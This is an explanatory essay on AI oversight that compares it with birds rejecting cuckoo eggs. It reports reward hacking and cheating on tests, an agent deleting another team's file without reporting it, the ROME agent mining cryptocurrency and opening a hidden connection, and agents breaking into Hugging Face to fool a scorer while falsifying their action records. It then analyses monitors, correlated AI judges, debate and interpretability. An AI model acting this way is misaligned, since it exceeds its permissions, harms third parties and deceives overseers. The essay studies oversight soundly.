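A manipulative chatbot has to influence the person judging it, but that person may never encounter other kinds of exploitation. A company can bill for more than it delivered, and an AI system can use computers without permission or get its answers by a forbidden method. An overseer can inspect the finished work, as a host bird inspects an egg, or look for separate evidence of how the system produced it, such as network traffic or a log of its actions.

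### Charges that users can't check

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single symbol. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that a company can divide the same text into tokens in several ways. In their example, a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus"). The company, rather than the model, could exploit the customer by reporting four tokens ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charging twice as much.

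Let $n$ be the number of tokens the model generated, $\tilde{n}$ the number the provider reports, $r$ the price of a token and $c$ the cost of working out a false division. By misreporting, the provider gains

$$r(\tilde{n} - n) - c$$

At $10 per million tokens, a customer who uses a billion tokens should pay $10,000. Overstating the count by 5% would bring in another $500, minus the cost of computing the false division into tokens.

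The customer can't detect this by reading the answer, because the text is identical either way. In the egg model, the gap $\delta$ between honest and exploitative items is zero.

Customers would have a separate trace to check if providers published the probability that the model gave to each possible next token. A customer could then object that the model would almost never have split "Damascus" into four tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible division is computationally hard. But a dishonest provider can overcharge with any plausible division that is longer than the real one, and they wrote a fast algorithm that finds some. In many of their tests, the extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the algorithm. They recommend charging by the character instead of by the token, since "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it.

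Their work shows that overcharging is possible and can be profitable, but not that any company does it. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because customers would have no way of detecting it. Other researchers they cite have designed audits for two related tricks: adding tokens to the hidden reasoning that some models do before answering, and running a cheaper model than the one the customer is paying for.

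### Mining cryptocurrency during training

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports on ROME, an AI agent that researchers affiliated with Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, were training to carry out software tasks. During training, ROME began using the researchers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that can earn digital money. It also opened a hidden connection from their servers to an outside computer. Neither action was part of its instructions or necessary for its tasks.

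The researchers discovered this through security alerts, not through the measurements they used to follow ROME's progress. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers, including traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with their training logs, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

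The firewall detected a problem, but people had to work out the cause. Reed warblers can fail at a similar point, when they try to reject a cuckoo's egg but remove one of their own instead.

The discovery also depended on the unusual network traffic ROME produced. An agent that wasted the same processors on calculations that stayed on the servers might not have set off the firewall.

### Cheating on assigned tasks

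An agent can also take credit for work it hasn't properly done. AI researchers call this reward hacking when the agent gets a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

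In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Anyone who checked only whether there was more space would have approved the work.

These figures measure how often agents cheat, not how often overseers notice. Gray Swan writes its own scenarios, so it presumably knows where the tempting shortcuts are, but someone who gives an agent ordinary work may not.

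*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives more detail on which cues reveal cheating. AISI used a second AI model to read the full record of each cybersecurity test, including the tested model's reasoning and actions. Every model AISI examined had tried to cheat in some tests.

Easier checks were less reliable. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. A security alert exposed one case, in which AISI had accidentally set an impossible task and the model tried to get into AISI's own test systems from an outside service.

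More capable models did not cheat more often in these tests, and AISI thinks the differences between models depend largely on how developers trained them. But it expects cheating by more capable models to be harder to detect and more damaging when it succeeds.

It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's Astra to show its ability at chess against a very strong opponent. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing the other, and never mentioned the program in its final report. When Hoang added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra didn't use the program in any of the next five attempts.

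Astra may therefore have misunderstood the first instructions rather than ignored them. But either way, an overseer who read only its final reports would have overestimated how well it played chess.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had intended to keep most of the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

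*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer didn't perform the check they were trying to get around, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

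OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the first two warnings listed in the table.

| Date in 2026 | What people or their tools noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July security response did not learn of the board's existence |
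| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity made a shared service fail | Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to clear the board, and resumed testing |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion | Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it |
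| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in nine days after the attack on Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July, and 69 days after the first message on the board, which dates from 12 May.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI tool sorted through the company's security data and found a combination of signals that suggested an intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible.

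OpenAI didn't know either. Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

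Reed warblers can combine their own observations with their neighbours' warnings. OpenAI also had evidence from more than one source by the end of June, but it did not combine it in time. It acknowledges, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

However, it's easy to pick out the important warnings afterwards. To judge whether the staff on call in June made a poor decision, we would need to know how many similar alerts were harmless. If nearly all of them were, stopping a test for each one would have caused many needless interruptions.

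### Finished work and separate traces

In most of these cases, a closer look at the finished work would have revealed little. In another example from OpenAI's investigation, an agent had to recreate a piece of software during training. It got access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. An overseer who compared the answer with the original could not have found a fault, because the two were the same.

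OpenAI found this case when it reviewed old training records after the break-in. By then, training had already rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI also found that agents had probed their test systems in forbidden ways increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the attack. It says this training may have contributed to the model's later behaviour. That is what we would expect if approval makes undetected exploitation more common, though OpenAI has not shown that the training caused the attack.

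Hosts also use evidence other than the egg itself, such as the sight of a cuckoo or a neighbour's alarm call. But a warbler can learn from these only that its nest may contain a cuckoo's egg, and it still has to find the egg by its appearance. An overseer, by contrast, can use a log to see which agent took which action, even when the work itself looks perfect.

This advantage depends on the log being accurate. The agents in the July incident wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their actions, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. These agents did not seem to be trying to disguise their written reasoning, which often stated their plans openly. They were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but a person who relied on the altered parts of the record would also have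 been misled. If overseers reward agents for clean records, the agents may get better at making their records look clean even if their behavior does not improve.

### How much goes unnoticed?

Everyone knows about these cases because someone or something detected them. If a check catches a share $q$ of all exploitation, then

$$\text{detected rate} = q \times \text{true rate}$$

We can't tell from detected cases alone how much exploitation a check misses. If it detects exploitation in 5% of work, the true rate could be 5%, with every case caught, or 50%, with a tenth of cases caught.

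Audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, have detected very different rates of cheating. An audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of records. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 tasks and examined every record. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed an average of 41.5% of tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. They therefore passed by cheating in 15.4% of runs, about 50 times NIST's rate.

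The two audits covered different models, so we can't attribute the whole gap to a more thorough search. NIST warns that its figures show only the cases its tool detected, which may not be all of them.

Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. Under the strictest instructions, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when instructed not to. The models also cheated differently, with fewer searching the web for solutions and more probing the test systems. An auditor who looked only for web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked.

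AISI tried to estimate how much its monitor missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. This test can't measure how often the monitor misses cheating that people also overlook, so AISI treats its rates as minimum estimates. Biologists avoid this problem by adding the foreign eggs to the nests, so they know how many the hosts fail to reject.

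## What can human overseers do that host birds cannot?

Overseers can copy the biologists and plant faults of their own among real work. This shows them how often a check misses those faults and how often it flags honest work. To decide what to do about a flag, they also need to know roughly how common exploitation is.

### What to do about a flag

Suppose one piece of AI work in 1,000 is exploitative, and a check flags 90% of exploitative work but also 1% of honest work. Out of 100,000 pieces, it flags 90 of the 100 exploitative ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 8% of the flags are correct. An overseer who refuses everything flagged refuses about 11 honest pieces for each exploitative one. This is worthwhile under the threshold rule for eggs only if approving an exploitative piece does more than about 11 times as much harm as refusing an honest one.

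If one piece in 20 is exploitative, the same check flags 4,500 exploitative pieces and 950 honest ones, so 83% of the flags are correct. Refusing flagged pieces then reduces total harm even if a miss is only a quarter as harmful as a false alarm.

An overseer can check again before approving or refusing work. A redstart can also inspect an egg again, but it uses the same eyes and the same template each time, while an overseer can ask someone else or run a different test. Suppose refusing honest work wastes 10 hours, approving exploitative work does 200 hours' worth of damage, and a second check takes one hour. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the average losses per flag are as follows.

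| Response to a flag | If 1 piece in 1,000 is exploitative | If 1 piece in 20 is exploitative |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the work anyway | 16.5 hours | 165 hours |
| Refuse it | 9.2 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Check again and follow the second result | 2.7 hours | 17.5 hours |

The second check clears a lot of honest work when exploitation is rare, because most flags are then false alarms. It clears little honest work when exploitation is common, and it wrongly clears a tenth of the exploitative work that the first check caught.

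An overseer can't use planted faults to find out which column applies. The research group EleutherAI used OpenAI's monitoring of real conversations and Google DeepMind's simulated tests of agents to estimate that developers currently observe misbehaviour in 1–5% of cases. If 1% of work were exploitative, about half of the flags in this example would be correct. But the observed rate excludes misbehaviour that the monitors missed, and some of the simulated tests gave the agents incentives to misbehave.

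### Are two checks better than one?

In the 1-in-1,000 example, work that both checks flag is 89% likely to be exploitative. This figure assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both are AI models trained on similar data, they may flag the same unusual but legitimate program and miss the same well-hidden fault.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both are wrong together with probability

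$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When pairs of language models judged whether claims were true, the correlation between their errors was about 0.25. If we use that value for both kinds of error in the example, the two checks together miss 3.3% of exploitative work instead of 1%. They also agree on far more false alarms. Out of 100,000 pieces, both would flag 83 exploitative ones and 257 honest ones, so the chance that a double flag is correct falls from 89% to 24%. The second check is still worth having because the average loss per flag is 4.6 hours, half the loss from refusing outright.

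Adding more AI judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The correlation here was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten judges worth about 3.5.

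Using models from different developers doesn't solve this. Kohli's nine models came from seven families. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not consistently change how many false claims both models accepted. The problem may also grow, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that better models make more similar mistakes.

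A person may be a more independent second judge than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, and cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 between people. But people also share weaknesses, and most participants in the manipulation experiments didn't notice the manipulation. Evidence that doesn't depend on judging the agent's work may be better still. A firewall exposed ROME's cryptocurrency mining without evaluating the agent's work, so convincing work could not have prevented detection.

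Overseers can also find some mistakes that models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two models label both statements true, they must share a mistake. But if both label the false statement true and the true one false, their answers are consistent and the test doesn't detect the mistake.

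All these studies measured ordinary mistakes. A system trying to get exploitative work approved could target weaknesses the checkers share, which would make their errors more correlated than the studies suggest.

### Learning from work known to be clean

Coots mostly avoid imprinting on the wrong chicks because the first chicks to hatch in their nests are usually their own. An overseer can similarly start with work that is very likely to be honest, such as work people did before they had the system, or answers to problems that someone has solved independently.

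Overseers can't safely assume that work was done without cheating just because it passed a check. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, 37% of the successful runs involved cheating, so the full set of successful runs would have been a poor source of examples of good work.

EleutherAI recommends keeping old models and records of how people used them, so that researchers can re-examine them with newer tests. Anthropic has done something similar in its published safety reports, and the same models have tended to score worse as the tests improved. A system's apparently clean record may therefore only reflect the tests available at the time. If newer tests eventually stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model, that is some evidence that they have found most of it, although a very capable system might control what it reveals.

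A clean standard can also go out of date. A new system may do honest work in an unfamiliar way, and a checker that has learned only from older examples might reject it. Rothstein raised the same problem for birds with an inherited template.

### Tests that a system can't prepare for

A drongo's egg signature works because a cuckoo doesn't know which pattern it will have to match. Overseers can create the same difficulty by choosing their tests after the system has handed in its work.

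Suppose a program gives the wrong answer for one input in five. A system that knows the test inputs in advance can make sure the program handles them correctly. If the overseer instead draws 10 new inputs at random, the program passes all of them with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. With 20 inputs, the probability is 1%. A correct program passes every time, so extra tests catch more faults without rejecting correct programs, as long as the overseer knows the right answers.

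However, random tests rarely catch a fault that appears only for one special input. They also don't reveal extra actions that leave the result intact, so the database with an unauthorised password would pass any test of whether it was tidy. The system must also be unable to see the tests. This is a real concern because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers to learn how a scorer worked.

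### Keeping up checks when nothing happens

Reed warblers at Wicken Fen defended their nests less as cuckoos declined. Human overseers can avoid a similar decline in vigilance by committing to audit a fixed share of work, chosen at random, however long they go without finding exploitation.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 pieces of AI work a week and audits 200 of them, and an audit detects exploitation half the time when it is present. If exploitation suddenly rises from one piece in 1,000 to one in 20, the audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case within a week. If the company had become complacent and cut the audits to 20, the chance would be 40%.

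It takes many clean audits to show that exploitation is rare. With these audits, 600 clean results in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of exploitation was below about 1%. It would take about 6,000 to show that it was below 0.1%.

A fixed rate also doesn't guarantee that auditors stay attentive. Planted faults can help, because they give auditors something to find and let the overseer see when detection is getting worse. The faults need to vary, though, or the overseer could miss a blind spot like the robins' for blue eggs.

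Audits take time, and under the threshold rule, checks should be stricter when the risk is higher. A fixed audit rate therefore makes most sense as a minimum, with more audits after a warning.

### Can AI help a weaker judge?

AI systems may know more than the people who judge their work, so researchers are testing whether other AI systems can help those people. One method is debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them.

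In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A conversation with a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements, made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

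Combining several people's independent votes after a debate raised accuracy to 62.5%. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised it to 65.3%, the best result, but groups were still wrong about a third of the time. Letting people discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy.

AI judges benefited less reliably. With no added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a judge that can't follow the arguments may do better without them.

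A critic can help a weaker judge tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making it stricter. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming or logic problems and a critic comment on its answer. Without a critic, the solver defended its own answer to a weaker AI judge. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic reduced the judge's approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before.

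The other two pairings showed no benefit. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Where critiques helped, a single one gave most of the benefit, so a long debate may be unnecessary. With only five pairings, these explanations are tentative.

AI advisers can also work through their disagreements together before reporting to the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this improved results for the weakest judges by an average of 6.3% compared with debate, but slightly worsened them for stronger judges. The advisers' agreement would be misleading if they had made the same mistake.

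These experiments tested debate on finished models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests it during training, when a model can learn to exploit its judge. The researchers trained a model on maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, the judge, accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers.

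But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials, its critiques became longer and longer, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but risked leaving too little space for a good argument. The judge's preference for long critiques resembles the warblers' response to a cuckoo chick's rapid calls, except that people could change the rules.

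### How far can weaker systems oversee stronger ones?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which a "guard" tries to stop or see through an opponent. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If a guard has a rating of $E_G$ at a game and its opponent $E_H$, the guard wins with probability

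$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so a guard 400 points behind wins about one game in 11.

Overseers might avoid facing such a large gap directly. A trusted weak system could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee another slightly stronger than itself, and so on. But every step has to work. If each of four steps independently succeeds 80% of the time, the chain succeeds only 41% of the time.

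Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first guard in general ability.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

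Debate appears to work much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success in the other games also falls as the capability gap between overseer and agent grows.

More encouragingly, guards gained more from greater general ability than their opponents did in every game except backdoor code. There the opponents gained more, mainly because more capable models were better at writing faults that worked. They were no better at hiding a fault once it worked. These are simple games with models from 2025 or earlier that were told to play the villain, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chance of successfully overseeing a real system.

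### Reading a model's internal activity

A warbler can judge a cuckoo's egg only from the outside, but developers can examine the calculations inside a model while it works. Research on how to do this is called interpretability.

Interpretability may become more important as models explain less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. An overseer who reads only the written reasoning could therefore miss more. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could help within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google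 DeepMind's team.

Gorbett and colleagues tested probes, which are simple tools that use a model's internal activity to classify a claim as true or false. Two models both accepted the same false claim in 13.3% of cases when judged by their answers, and in 9.1% when judged by probes. The rate fell because the probes were more accurate, but their mistakes were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers. Reading internal activity may therefore improve a check without making it independent.

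Lindsey argues that the decline in readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, test and use tools that read a model's internal activity. If exploitation is rare, even an imperfect tool could save a lot of honest work from being rejected when used as a second check on flagged work.

### A race between oversight and capability

EleutherAI built a mathematical model of whether oversight can keep up as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. It divides this work into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct the next systems, and uncooperative work, which makes that harder. Some uncooperative work is accidental, because even cooperative developers make mistakes. The rest comes from uncooperative systems that pass on their tendencies.

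Let $q_u$ be the uncooperative share of the work, $k$ the share of cooperative effort that goes wrong by accident, and $O$ the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. Once AI does nearly all the work, the amount of new uncooperative work is

$$(1-O)\,[\,k(1-q_u) + q_u\,]$$

The main estimate starts with an uncooperative share of 5% and sets $k$ at 6.2%. Checks become less effective as systems grow more complex and uncooperative ones work on evading them, so $O$ falls from 28% today to about 19%. The uncooperative share then settles at about 25%. At that point, the terms in brackets come to about 0.30, and fixes reduce this to 0.24. The fixes also discard some work, leaving a total of 0.96, and 0.24 is 25% of that.

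EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high risk. In the model, developers could stay below that level by investing about three times as much in monitoring or by fixing known problems about six times as fast. Faster fixes alone would not bring the share much below 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have found.

These figures are uncertain. The model assumes that all current misbehaviour can be passed on to later systems. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%. The model also assumes that developers never mistake cooperative work for uncooperative work. This is a serious omission when deciding how much to monitor, because if exploitation is rare, stricter checks could lead developers to discard a lot of honest work.

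The model suggests that observed misbehaviour is a useful warning. Of the futures EleutherAI simulated, 35% ended well. The share was 60% among those where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's by the time AI contributed as much as people to building AI. But for every good future there was a bad one with almost the same observed rate, so a clean record can't prove that a system is safe.

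### When people depend on the system

In the race model, developers keep fixing the problems they find. In practice, they may not if the fix means giving up a system they rely on. Some reed warblers pecked at a model egg and then kept it, since the only way to get rid of it was to abandon the clutch.

Suppose a company knows that its AI system wastes 100 hours of staff time a month for its own ends but also saves 1,000. If nothing can replace the system, the company does better by keeping it. If an honest system could do the same job and switching would take 600 hours, the company would recover that time in six months. But if staff have forgotten how to do the work and other software relies on the old system, switching might take 6,000 hours, which would take five years to recover. Removing the system can therefore be a bad choice even without a threat of retaliation like the cowbird's.

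The problem is worse if the system also helps with oversight. EleutherAI argues that people will need AI assistance to keep up with more capable AI, and that they could lose this assistance if they fall behind. Someone who shut down an untrustworthy system might also lose the tool that was checking several others. A replacement from the same developer could have the same fault.

A warbler can't make its clutch easier to abandon, but people can prepare to replace a system before they find a problem with it. They can keep a second system ready, make sure staff can still do essential work, and avoid letting one system be the only check on others. EleutherAI suggests using older, better-tested systems to develop new AI. These precautions are expensive to maintain when nothing is wrong, and the older systems may do less. But the 600-hour switch in the example is worth making within a year, while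 a company that had let the switch grow to 6,000 hours might reasonably decide to live with the exploitation.
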